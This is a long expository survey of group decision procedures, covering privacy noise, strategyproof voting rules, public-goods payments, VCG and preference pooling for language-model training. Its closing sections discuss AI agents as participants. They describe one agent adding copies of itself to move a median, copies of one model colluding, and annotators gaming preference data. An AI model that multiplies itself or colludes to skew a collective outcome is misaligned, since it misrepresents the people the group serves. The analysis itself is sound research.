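Differential privacy addresses what hidden computation leaves open, which is how much the published result reveals about each person. It requires that the result be almost equally likely whatever any one person's data are. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

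P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0, the result can't depend on anyone's data, so it is useless. If ε is 1.1, changing one person's answer can make any result at most about three times as likely. This holds no matter what an observer already knows, even everyone else's answers. The same bound limits how much anyone can change the result by lying.

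A mediator who knows the exact total can achieve this by adding random noise to the total before publishing it. The noise must be large enough to hide the biggest difference one person could make. For a count of yes votes, that difference is one vote. At an ε of 1.1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 votes, which in a poll of 400 people is only about 0.3 percentage points.

The same privacy guarantee causes much larger errors in small groups. In the three-agent example at x = 0.5, changing one ideal point can change the total by up to 1, so noise for the same ε has a standard deviation of about 1.3, while the total is only −0.1. Dividing the noise by three gives an error of 0.43 in the estimated mean, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 agents, the same noise causes an error of 0.0013.

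### Answering with a coin toss

If people don't trust the mediator, they can add noise themselves. Stanley Warner proposed a way to do this, randomised response, in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. In one version, each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is. Each person therefore gives their true answer with probability 3/4.

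If 60% of people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%. The mediator knows the odds, so it can estimate the true share by doubling the observed share and subtracting 0.5, which gives 2 × 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.6. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes was sincere. A yes is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

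Doubling the observed share also doubles its sampling error, so the mediator needs about four times as many respondents for the same precision. More generally, if people give their true answer with probability q, the number of respondents needed grows with 1/(2q − 1)². The number needed to offset mistaken comparisons follows the same formula, apart from a constant factor, because a deliberately random answer obscures the truth as much as an honest mistake does.

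| Chance of a true answer | ε | Respondents for a standard error of at most 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No protection | 400 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 625 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 10,000 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 40,000 |

The coin tosses reduce precision more for minority views. When 5% of people hold an opinion, 400 direct answers estimate that share with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. With the coin tosses, the standard error is 4.5 points, almost as large as the share itself, and matching the precision of direct answers takes about 17 times as many respondents. A mediator who relies on these estimates could easily miss a small group.

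Protecting privacy without trusting anyone therefore requires much more noise. For 400 people and an ε of 1.1, the coin tosses add noise with a standard deviation of about 17 votes, compared with 1.3 votes when a trusted mediator adds the noise. Secure aggregation can reduce this difference. Each person adds a small random amount to their answer and then masks the result, so that only the noisy total becomes visible. The individual amounts would be too small to protect an answer visible to the mediator, but together they protect the total. People who collude can subtract the noise they added themselves, so the others must add slightly more to compensate.

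### Every round costs more privacy

The values of ε add up when the same people answer repeatedly. If someone answers the same question nine times with fresh coin tosses each time, the majority of their answers will be true about 95% of the time. They could avoid this by tossing the coins once and repeating the answer, but in a propose-and-respond loop the question changes with the proposal.

A person answering ten questions with the same total ε as one answer that is true 75% of the time would have to give the true answer to each question only 52.7% of the time. Each question would then need about 330 times as many respondents as it would without noise, compared with four times as many for the single question. More careful accounting of the privacy loss can reduce the number of respondents needed over many rounds, if people accept a tiny chance of a larger leak.

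A mediator can also draw new people for every round, as Iterative Local Voting does, so that nobody reveals more than one answer. The published drafts can still expose that answer. If each voter edits the draft alone, the difference between two successive drafts is that voter's edit. Garg and colleagues' batches of ten hide single edits from an outsider, but nine voters who share their edits with each other can still work out the tenth. Adding random noise to each published draft would protect the tenth voter too, and because the noise is random, later rounds can average it out.

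## Can participants gain by answering falsely?

An agent can sometimes move the outcome closer to what it wants by answering falsely. In the running example, three agents with ideal points of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 must agree on a number between 0 and 1. If the mediator asks for their ideal points and takes the mean, honest answers give 0.467. The third agent wants a higher number, so it gains by reporting 1, which raises the mean to 0.5. The other two want a lower number, so each gains by reporting 0.

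If all three reason this way, they report 0, 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0.333. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own report. The first two would like a lower outcome but can't report less than 0, and the third would like a higher one but can't report more than 1. The first two end up better off than with honest reports, but the third loses more than they gain together, so the sum of squared distances rises from 0.287 to 0.340.

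The outcome now depends on the permitted range of reports. If the mediator accepted any number up to 2, the third agent would report 2 and the mean would be 0.667, although nobody's preferences had changed. Adding agents doesn't help. With a million agents at each ideal point, a single report hardly moves the mean, but an agent who cares only about the outcome loses nothing by exaggerating. So these agents still report 0 or 1, and the result stays at 0.333.

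With the median, no agent gains by lying. The agent at 0.2 wants a number below 0.3, but any report below 0.3 leaves the median unchanged, and a report above 0.3 raises it. The agent at 0.9 wants a number above 0.3, but any report above 0.3 leaves the median unchanged, and a report below 0.3 lowers it. The agent at 0.3 already has its ideal point. A procedure is strategyproof if no agent can gain by answering falsely, whatever the others do.

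### Why the median is an exception

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that strategyproof rules are rare. Their theorem covers rules that pick one option from voters' rankings without using chance, accept any ranking, and have at least three options that can win. Every such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins, or open to manipulation, meaning that a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

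The theorem still applies when the mediator asks questions over several rounds. If every voter had a way of answering that was best whatever the others did, the mediator could collect the rankings at the start and work out all the answers itself. The procedure would then be a strategyproof rule for rankings.

Adding randomness to the rule helps only a little. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if a strategyproof rule always picks an option that everyone ranks first whenever there is one, it must pick a voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and adopt that voter's favourite. This is fair in a sense, but it ignores what voters think of the other options.

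The median is an exception because the agents' rankings in the example are restricted. Each agent has one ideal point and likes other numbers less the further they lie from it on either side, which economists call single-peaked preferences. In 1980, Hervé Moulin identified all the strategyproof rules for such preferences that use only the ideal points, treat agents alike and always give a Pareto optimal outcome. With n agents, each of these rules combines the n reports with n − 1 fixed numbers and takes the median of the whole list.

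For three agents, the mediator chooses two fixed numbers. Adding 0 and 1 gives the ordinary median, 0.3, and adding 0 twice gives the lowest ideal point, 0.2. Adding 1/3 and 2/3 gives 0.333, the same outcome that strategic agents reach under the mean. The two outcomes also match for other ideal points, so a mediator who expects agents to exaggerate under the mean can use this median to get the same result from honest reports.

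The theorem is much harder to escape when the group chooses several numbers. Taking the median on each item is still strategyproof if agents judge each item separately, though we saw earlier that the result may not be Pareto optimal. If what an agent wants for one item depends on the outcome for another, the method is no longer strategyproof. Suppose three residents set the budgets for a road and a park. The third would ideally spend 0.5 on each, but cares most about keeping the total at 1. The others report 0.1 and 0.9 for the road, and both report 0.9 for the park, so the park gets 0.9 whatever the third resident reports. If the third resident honestly reports 0.5 for the road, the total is 1.4, but falsely reporting 0.1 keeps it at 1.

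Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that if agents may have any continuous, convex preferences, every strategyproof rule whose possible outcomes vary in at least two dimensions is a dictatorship. Preferences are convex if an agent never ranks a mixture of two outcomes below both of them.

### Directions, edits and demands

Gupta and colleagues prove that exaggerated utilities have no effect on DiBS, because the mediator never uses them, but they prove nothing about false directions or false ideal points. In the running example DiBS settles at the mean of the ideal points, so it is as easy to manipulate as the mean. An agent can manipulate it without stating a false ideal point. If the mediator finds each ideal point by following the agent's answers, the agent at 0.9 can keep answering "higher" until the proposal reaches 1. If the other two keep answering "lower" until the proposal reaches 0, DiBS ends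 at 0.333, and all the answers would look consistent to the mediator.

In Iterative Local Voting, Garg and colleagues note that an honest edit is always best for the last voter, unless the mediator has to adjust it to keep the draft within the permitted range. Earlier voters can sometimes gain by making a false edit, because they also influence what later voters do. Garg and colleagues think this matters little in a large population, since one voter's effect is negligible and planning a useful lie would require predicting the edits of voters the mediator hasn't drawn yet.

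Groups of voters could gain more by trading votes. Suppose one voter gains 3 from every extra $10 billion for defence and loses 1 from every extra $10 billion for health, while another gains 3 from health and loses 1 from defence. If both edit honestly under an L∞ limit of $10 billion, their edits cancel. If they agree to raise both items, each item in the draft rises by $20 billion, and each voter gains 6 and loses 2. Other voters may later undo some of these increases. Garg and colleagues mention such trades as a possible strategy under the L2 and L∞ limits and leave how to resist them to future work.

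Buyers in a market can gain by misstating their demand. In the earlier two-buyer market, Ana prefers to spend 80% of her budget on good 1. If she spends only 69% on it, its price falls from 1.20 to 1.09, and the price of good 2 rises from 0.80 to 0.91. She then gets 0.63 of good 1 and 0.34 of good 2, instead of 0.67 and 0.25. This benefits her as much as getting about 2% more of both goods would have. Ben's utility falls from 0.542 to 0.522.

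Unlike a false report under the mean, this lie has a downside for Ana, because she ends up with a bundle that isn't the best she could buy at the new prices. In a larger market she has less effect on prices, so a large distortion is no longer worthwhile. With ten buyers like Ana, ten like Ben and ten times the goods, the most one Ana can gain from a false demand is the equivalent of about 0.014% more of both goods. With a hundred of each buyer and a hundred times the goods, the gain is a hundred times smaller.

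John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite proved a general version of this result for exchange economies in 1976. As the economy grows, the gain from misstating demand shrinks towards zero, unless small changes in the economy can make equilibrium prices jump. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish later called a procedure "strategyproof in the large" if honesty becomes approximately optimal in large groups. But a small gain from lying doesn't guarantee an accurate outcome. Under the mean, an agent's gain also shrinks as the group grows, but its best report is still 0 or 1, whereas in the market its best report approaches the truth.

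### Paying for a public good

Prices work well for goods that each buyer consumes separately, but a park benefits everyone nearby, so each neighbour is tempted to let the others pay for it. Edmond Malinvaud adapted Walras's price adjustment to shared goods like this, and Drèze and de la Vallée Poussin did so independently in *A tâtonnement process for public goods* (1971).

Each agent states what one more unit would be worth to it in money. Let mᵢ be agent i's answer, c the cost of one more unit, and S the surplus:

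S = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ − c

The mediator increases provision at a rate of S, so the park grows while the stated values add up to more than the cost and shrinks if they add up to less. Agent i pays at a rate of

mᵢS − δᵢS²

where δᵢ is the agent's share of the surplus and the shares add up to 1. Each agent thus pays its full stated value for the increase and gets part of the surplus back. The payments add up to (S + c)S − S², or cS, which is exactly the cost of the increase.

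Suppose three neighbours finance a park that costs 6 per hectare. When the park has x hectares, another hectare is worth 5 − x to the first neighbour, 4 − x to the second and 3 − x to the third. At the start, S is 5 + 4 + 3 − 6 = 6. With equal shares, they pay approximately these amounts for the first 0.06 hectares.

| | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated value of the increase | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
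| Share of the surplus | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Payment | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

All three are better off by 0.12. The park stops growing at 2 hectares, where another hectare is worth 3, 2 and 1 to the neighbours, which together equal its cost. By then they have paid 6, 4 and 2, and each has gained 2 overall. The mediator needs only the total of the stated values to decide how fast the park should grow, but it needs the individual values to collect the payments.

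The procedure tempts agents to understate their values. If agent i's true value is vᵢ, it gains at a rate of

(vᵢ − mᵢ)S + δᵢS²

Giving a lower answer makes the park grow more slowly, but the agent also pays less for each part of it. If everyone is honest at the start, the first neighbour gains at a rate of 6²/3, or 12. If that neighbour states a value of 3.5 instead of 5, S falls to 4.5 and the rate rises to 1.5 × 4.5 + 4.5²/3, or 13.5.

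Honesty is still the safe choice. Laffont and Maskin (1983), in *A Characterization of Strongly Locally Incentive Compatible Planning Procedures with Public Goods*, credit Drèze and de la Vallée Poussin with showing that honesty is a maximin strategy, meaning it gives an agent the best worst-case outcome. An honest agent gains δᵢS², which is never negative. A neighbour who states 3.5 when the true value is 5 can lose if the others' answers are lower than expected. If S is −2, the park shrinks and the neighbour loses at a rate of about 1.67 because the compensation is too low.

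An agent who expects the others to value the park may well take that risk. Laffont and Maskin cite Roberts's 1979 proof that the procedure still converges to a Pareto optimum, though more slowly, if agents' answers form a Nash equilibrium at every moment. In the example, each neighbour would start by understating by 1, so the park would grow half as fast but still end at 2 hectares. With n agents who have equal shares, growth is n − 1 times slower than with honest answers, or 99 times slower with a hundred agents. The result also assumes that agents either know one another's preferences or find the equilibrium by adjusting their answers.

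Researchers then looked for procedures in which answering honestly is always an agent's best choice at each moment. *An incentive compatible planning procedure* (1978) introduced a procedure with stronger incentives than Malinvaud's and proved that it converges for a single public good, but had mixed results for more general economies. Laffont and Maskin note that early procedures of this kind, by Jerry Green and Laffont, could leave an agent worse off and had payments that didn't balance. They also show that under the original procedure, honesty is always best only when there are two agents who share the surplus equally.

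Fujigaki and Sato found a version that works for any number of agents, balances the payments and never makes an honest agent worse off. It shares the surplus equally and raises provision at a rate proportional to S to the power n − 1. With three neighbours, the rate is S². The first neighbour gains 72 at the start by answering honestly but only 60.75 by stating 3.5, because understating now slows the park's provision much more.

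The higher power makes this version impractical for large groups. With 100 agents, the rate is proportional to the 99th power of the surplus, so halving the surplus slows growth by a factor of 2⁹⁹. Even if the planner set a reasonable speed at the start, they would probably never see the park finished.

These guarantees also assume that agents care only about their immediate gain, but a patient agent might accept a loss now to influence later rounds. *Partial equilibrium approach to the free rider problem* suggests that the deepest manipulation happens on the way to equilibrium. Laffont and Maskin accept the assumption of immediate gain because economists already knew that no procedure can both make honesty best over the whole process and always reach a Pareto optimum. They also prove that no Pareto optimal procedure with sufficiently smooth rules can make honesty always best for coalitions,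 even when coalitions care only about their immediate gain.

According to *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning* (Andreff, 2026), Malinvaud's planning models remained theoretical and had no influence on French planning.

### Payments that make honesty worthwhile

If a group is choosing once among a few options, the mediator can use Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments. Each agent states how much money each option is worth to it, and the mediator picks the option with the highest total. Each agent pays the amount by which its participation reduces the total value that the others receive.

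Suppose two neighbours prefer a pond to a playground, by 3 and by 2, and a third prefers the playground by 4. The pond wins 5 to 4. Without the first neighbour, the playground would have won 4 to 2, so that neighbour pays 4 − 2 = 2. The second likewise pays 4 − 3 = 1. The third doesn't change the result and pays nothing.

Nobody can gain by lying alone. The first neighbour could claim that the pond is worth 10, but would still pay 2. The third could win by claiming more than 5 for the playground, but would then pay 5 for something worth 4. But the first two could gain by lying together. If both claim 10, either claim alone is enough for the pond to win, so neither pays anything.

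VCG payments need individual reports, since the mediator has to work out what would have happened without each agent. *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (Chen, Egerstedt and Wang, 2025) adds that the payments often don't balance. In the example, the neighbours pay 3 more than they receive, and returning this money could give them new reasons to lie. The paper also points out that existing VCG methods for distributed problems don't cover cases where each agent's costs depend on what all the others do, as with electricity when its price rises with total demand.

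In *Preferences for public goods*, Green and Laffont study a mediator that collects fewer reports by using a Groves procedure, one of the family of payment rules that includes VCG, with only a sample of the population. Each respondent then has more influence and so a stronger reason to answer honestly, and people who might collude have more trouble finding one another. But the mediator has to follow the sample's answers even if it has good reason to think the sample is unrepresentative, because honest answers would no longer be best for respondents if it corrected the result using its own beliefs.

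Payments can also discourage lying when there is no central mediator, as in Teranishi and colleagues' protocol for computing an average. Without payments, an agent could shift the average by starting from a false number or by breaking the rules later. The protocol charges a tax that the agents calculate jointly from encrypted reports, and a supervisor checks the payments at the end. If everyone else follows the protocol, an agent is guaranteed to gain little from either kind of manipulation. A small gain remains possible because a finite number of rounds gives only an approximate optimum, but it shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

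### Limiting what a lie can change

A mediator who can't use payments can try to limit how much one false answer affects the other agents. Ordinary differential privacy, which makes every result nearly independent of any one person's data, is too strict when each agent receives its own result. For example, a navigation service could hardly suggest a useful route if its suggestion barely depended on the driver's destination. Joint differential privacy requires only that a driver's report have little effect on the suggestions everyone else receives.

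Joint differential privacy gives drivers a reason to be honest. A driver might want to name a false destination so that the service sends other cars away from their road. But the lie hardly changes the other cars' routes, so its main effect is to give the driver directions to the wrong place.

Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, in *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, apply this idea to games in which a player's payoff depends on their own action and a few totals. In a stock market, for instance, an investor's payoff might depend on what they buy and on how far buyers outnumber sellers of each stock. The mediator can only collect reports and suggest actions, and players can lie to it or ignore its advice. Cummings and colleagues prove that such a mediator can make honest reporting and following the advice an approximate equilibrium. If everyone else does both,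 a player can gain at most an amount that grows no faster than

√d / n^(1/3)

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of totals and n the number of players. Halving this bound takes roughly eight times as many players.

The guarantee holds for any combination of preferences, whereas Azevedo and Budish's approach assumes that preferences come from a probability distribution. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of totals, so the method suits games with few totals. Cummings and colleagues also warn that a large market alone isn't enough, because even if each player has little effect on the others' payoffs, a mediator's algorithm might respond to one changed report by choosing a completely different equilibrium.

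When everyone shares the same outcome, an agent has no separate result that a lie could make worse. Ordinary differential privacy then limits how much an agent can gain by lying, but doesn't make honesty better than lying. In the running example, the agent at 0.9 would still do best to report 1. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that conventional differential privacy removes the incentive to be truthful because it makes all inputs indistinguishable.

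They study agents who exchange information only with their neighbours. In one of their examples, two owners of electric cars would both like to charge after midnight. The first owner claims that their household will use less electricity before midnight, and more afterwards, than it really will. The algorithm then moves some of the second car's charging to before midnight, which lowers the price when the first owner wants to charge but raises the total cost.

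Chen and colleagues' algorithm adds random noise to the messages and adjusts its steps so that no agent can gain more than a fixed amount by lying, however many rounds it runs. In the earlier methods they compare it with, this protection weakens as the number of rounds grows. Strengthening the protection makes the solution less accurate. Chen and colleagues focus on false information that agents enter at the start, because an agent can hardly predict the effects of changing later messages.

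Bounds based on differential privacy are much weaker against groups. If ε limits the effect of one agent's report, then kε limits the combined effect of k agents who lie together, as copies of one AI system might.

### Strategic answers in preference data

When developers pool comparisons to train a language model, annotators can influence the result through pairs that don't include their favourite answer. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Pooling picks B because its average win rate is 0.7, while A's is 0.6. An annotator who wants A to win can choose C over B, which lowers B's win rate without affecting A's.

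If just over a third of the majority do this, B's average win rate falls below 0.6 and A wins. They run little risk of ending up with C, whose average rises only from 0.2 to about 0.3. Because the comparisons are anonymous, the developer can't tell these answers from those of people who really prefer C to B.

With only two options, annotators would have no reason to lie, since a false answer could only help the option they like less. The incentive arises because pooling uses comparisons with C to rank A and B. If everyone answers honestly in this example, Nash learning from human feedback picks A. The minority can't change this by lying, because 60% of annotators would still prefer A to each alternative. But Gibbard's result on methods that use chance implies that some annotators in other populations could gain by lying under Nash learning too.

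Annotators can also gain influence by answering more consistently. In Gölz and colleagues' model with β at 5, someone who prefers B by 0.1 chooses it only 62% of the time, so their answers favour B by 24 percentage points. If they choose B every time, their answers favour it by 100 points, and they have about four times as much influence.

This could undo the modest protection that pooling gives to strong preferences. In the example with 19 people who care a lot about A and 81 who care slightly about B, honest answers give B 50.5% of the votes. If the 81 always choose B, it gets about 81%. A check for false answers wouldn't help, because they do prefer B. Annotators paid by the task probably have little reason to do this, but an organised group that cares about the model's behaviour might.

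### Answers bent by social pressure

People sometimes give false answers because others are watching. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) studies groups whose members vote by a show of hands and may follow an influential colleague. In their model, each person's public utility is a weighted average of their own true utility and everyone else's.

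In one of their examples, an influencer gives 90% of the weight to their own utility and 10% to a follower's. The follower gives 40% to their own and 60% to the influencer's. Suppose the influencer prefers option X to Y by 1, while the follower prefers Y by 1.2. The influencer's public preference for X is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1.2, or 0.78. The follower's is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.2, or 0.12, so the follower also publicly votes for X. The vote looks unanimous, although Y has the higher total utility.

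Adachi and colleagues prove that no rule for combining utilities with positive weights can always find the true consensus from public votes alone, unless everyone has the same favourite. This is a demanding standard, because the rule must give the right answer under every possible pattern of influence. When influence is weak, the public vote may often be right.

The proposed solution is to also collect some private votes, for example through individual interviews. Private votes are free from influence but cost more to collect than public votes. The algorithm compares the two to estimate who influences whom, then uses this estimate to correct the public votes. In the example, the follower's true preference is three times their public preference minus twice the influencer's, which gives 3 × 0.12 − 2 × 0.78 = −1.2.

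The method is a form of Bayesian optimisation: it uses the current estimates and their uncertainty to choose the next question. Adachi and colleagues prove that it learns the pattern of influence faster than it learns people's utilities, so the mediator can eventually stop collecting private votes. They also report that it reached a consensus faster and with less effort than other methods on ten artificial and real-world tasks, including setting a room's temperature and planning a trip.

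The correction can magnify errors. If the estimate of the follower's public preference is off by 0.1, the estimate of their true preference is off by 0.3. If the follower copied the influencer completely, no correction could recover the follower's own preference from their public votes. The mediator also has to know who cast each public vote and assume that people's utilities are on a common scale.

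A secret ballot or secure aggregation can hide everyone's answers with little effort, so a mediator who needs only a total may be able to avoid public votes. But privacy removes only the pressure to agree with others. Someone whose ideal point is 0.9 can still gain by privately reporting 1 to a mediator who takes the mean.

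## What changes when the participants are AI systems?

An AI system can take part in a group decision on a person's behalf, like an assistant that compares draft budgets for a resident. Its answers should then match what the person wants. An AI system can also have goals or assigned tasks of its own that conflict with those of other systems, as when purchasing agents from several companies compete for the same warehouse. There may then be no person to check its answers against, and the mediator has to decide what counts as one agent.

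### Tireless respondents, unreliable answers

A language model can answer as many questions as the mediator asks, but few residents would answer as many as DiBS needs. Finding one preferred direction for a budget with many items can take around 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and DiBS needs new directions in every round.

However, asking again reduces only random errors, and language models also make systematic ones. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested models that chose between pairs of policy proposals. Without extra training, they always picked the first proposal. Even with training, some models gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time. A mediator can ask every question in both orders, so that an answer based only on position counts once for each option and cancels out. Such corrections work only for biases the mediator knows about.

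A language model may also report a preference that the person never expressed. Suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, cherries and dates, and an assistant has to choose for them between a bundle with an apple and a date and a bundle with a banana and a cherry. The ranking doesn't settle this, since the first bundle contains both their favorite and their least favorite fruit. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions of this kind. All four almost always chose the bundle whose top item ranked higher, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

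Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks, but on one of them it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer when the stated preferences were enough to decide.

The four models fill this gap in the same way, so the error won't cancel out when a mediator adds up answers from many assistants. If a thousand residents have ranked single projects but never said how they would trade one big project against several small ones, their assistants may all favour the big one, and the total would show a consensus that no resident had expressed.

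### Writing a critique on someone's behalf

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stand in for individual people. They used records of 1,662 online discussions among 2,290 people in the UK, in groups of three to five. Each group discussed a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. The participants wrote their opinions, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a statement they might all accept. Each participant criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

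The researchers trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write a participant's critique based on the question, the participant's opinion and the draft. They trained them on 1,332 discussions and tested them on the other 330, which involved new people and new questions.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative need not reproduce a person's words if the group's outcome is just as good for its members. They therefore had the mediator revise each draft again using the models' critiques, and used another model to predict how much the participants would agree with the result. Predicted agreement fell considerably when the critiques came from models without the special training, but little or not at all when they came from the trained models, even when these replaced the whole group's critiques.

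But judging a representative by the outcome can hide its mistakes. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one critique, a large language model that compared the final statements found little difference between good and bad representatives. They think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. The median can hide mistakes too. In the running example, a representative for the agent at 0.9 could report 0.4 without changing the outcome, so it would seem perfect. Jarrett and colleagues' formal definition reduces this problem by requiring equally good outcomes under a range of mediators, but their experiment used only one.

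No human rated the new statements, so the results depend on models' predictions of what people would accept. Participants still wrote their own opinions, which made the models' task easier. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger model raised the same worry, while the smaller one only praised the draft. But the participant mentioned having made this point earlier, so the larger model may just have repeated it. Jarrett and colleagues recommend using such models to simulate decisions and test procedures, not to replace people in real decisions.

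### Predicting people who were never asked

A mediator who needs only a total may not need a faithful representative for each person. In a study first published in 2024, Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo ask whether a model trained on a small sample can help estimate what a larger group wants. They use data from an online experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 participants made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the two main candidates' programmes.

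Six language models were trained on some participants' choices and on details such as their age, education and political orientation. The models then predicted other participants' choices from the same kinds of details alone. When half the participants were in the training set, the most accurate model, Llama 2, predicted about 77% of the others' choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

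He measured what the group wanted by how often each proposal won its comparisons. He then compared estimates of these win rates with the actual rates among all 267 participants, using R², which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if they are unrelated. Estimates from a random 5% of participants, or about 13 people, had an R² of about 0.30. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants, about 51 people, raised it to about 0.75. With a sample of 25%, the predictions raised R² by only 0.07 to 0.10.

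Thirteen people made about 430 choices, so each proposal appeared in only about 13 comparisons, and its win rate was mostly noise. A model can improve on these win rates by using the results for one proposal to help estimate how similar ones would do.

However, R² doesn't measure whether the estimated shares are right. If three proposals have actual win rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, estimates of 10%, 50% and 90% would still have an R² of 1. A mediator who relied on them would rank the proposals correctly but overestimate how much supporters of the first and third proposals disagree with everyone else.

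The 51 predicted participants also don't add as much information as 51 real ones, because one model's errors tend to go in the same direction. If the errors in any two of n predictions have a correlation of c, the average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent predictions. With 51 predictions and a correlation of just 0.1, this is 8.5. Taking the majority view of the six models didn't improve on the single models, which suggests that they may share many of their errors. All six also predicted left-leaning and college-educated participants more accurately than others. Newer models might be more accurate, but people whose preferences the model gets wrong would still be misrepresented in the total, and they would have no answer of their own to correct it with.

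### Ninety copies of one model

When AI systems take part on their own behalf, even counting them is difficult. Suppose 100 agents vote between A and B. Ninety are copies of one model and prefer A, while the other ten are all different models and prefer B. If each model had one vote, B would win by ten to one. But when each agent has one vote, the total is 90% for A, whether those votes come from copies of one model or from 90 independently built agents.

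The right count depends on why the copies prefer A. If each copy works for a different person and prefers A because that person does, 90 people want A and the mediator should count all of them. If the copies prefer A because of how a company trained the model, one company has in effect cast 90 votes.

A strategyproof procedure doesn't solve this problem. In the running example, the agent at 0.9 can't raise the median by lying, but it can by adding two copies of itself. The ideal points then become 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the median rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

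A mediator could instead use secure aggregation within each group to collect a separate total for each model. It would then see that all 90 votes for A came from one model. But if only one agent runs a model, that model's total exposes the agent's answer, and the mediator must also verify which model each agent runs on. A company could also make slightly different versions of a model and register them separately. Giving each person or organisation one vote, however many agents they run, avoids some of these problems but requires the mediator to know who controls every agent.

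### Groups that talk before they vote

If the copies interact first, their number can also change what they prefer. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied groups of copies of the same model. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. Both gained points if the words matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered their recent encounters but were not told to bring the whole group to agreement.

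The researchers measured how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible recent history. They could then simulate groups of thousands without running the model. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his".

Almost all the groups settled on one word, but not necessarily the one that a single agent would have picked. GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet its groups settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and in 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. Individual copies of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In almost every case, a large enough group always reached the same result, but the size needed ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

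These agents scored points only for matching their partners, so Flint and colleagues' results may not carry over to agents with strong preferences about the outcome. The results do show that unanimity in a large group of copies can result from their interaction. A mediator who wants to know the agents' initial preferences has to ask them before they talk to each other.

Showing agents one another's answers can have a similar effect. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents choosing between two opinions. In each step, one agent saw everyone else's current opinion and then gave its own. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

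½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second, h is the model's bias towards the first opinion, and β measures how strongly the model responds to the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. When 80% of the group holds the second opinion, that rate falls to 12%. If fewer than about 60% of agents hold the second opinion at the start, a large group drifts to 99% support for the first. If more do, it drifts to 97% support for the second. The agents have the same bias in both cases, so the difference in the final totals comes from where the group started.

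De Marzo and colleagues found that with the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of opinion pairs were in the range where a group could get stuck with the opinion its members were biased against. They could also move a group to that opinion by adding agents that never changed theirs, and the group kept it after those agents left. In their main example they added 35 such agents to a group of 50, although their abstract describes the number needed as small.

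A mediator can reduce this effect by collecting all the answers before publishing a total. Some of the effect remains in a propose-and-respond loop, because each new proposal reveals something about what the other participants wanted.

### Same preferences, different outcomes

In some systems, nobody collects the answers, and AI agents combine their preferences by adjusting to one another. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies agents that each have their own preferences over possible answers to a prompt. In each round, an agent changes how often it gives each answer, trying to better satisfy its own preferences without moving too far from a reference. The reference is either its own fixed starting point or an average of what the agents it observes are doing. The agent judges each answer against a benchmark, which is also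 either fixed or an average of the other agents' current answers.

In an example with three agents, the first values answer X at 6 and answer Y at 0, while the other two value Y at 1 and X at 0. A third answer never ranks first. The agents' influence depends on who observes whom, and here the first agent has 25% of the total influence and the others have 37.5% each.

| What agents average from one another | Outcome |
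|---|---|
| The reference only | All settle on X |
| The reference and the benchmark | All settle on Y |
| The benchmark only | They keep disagreeing |
| Neither | Each follows its own preferences |

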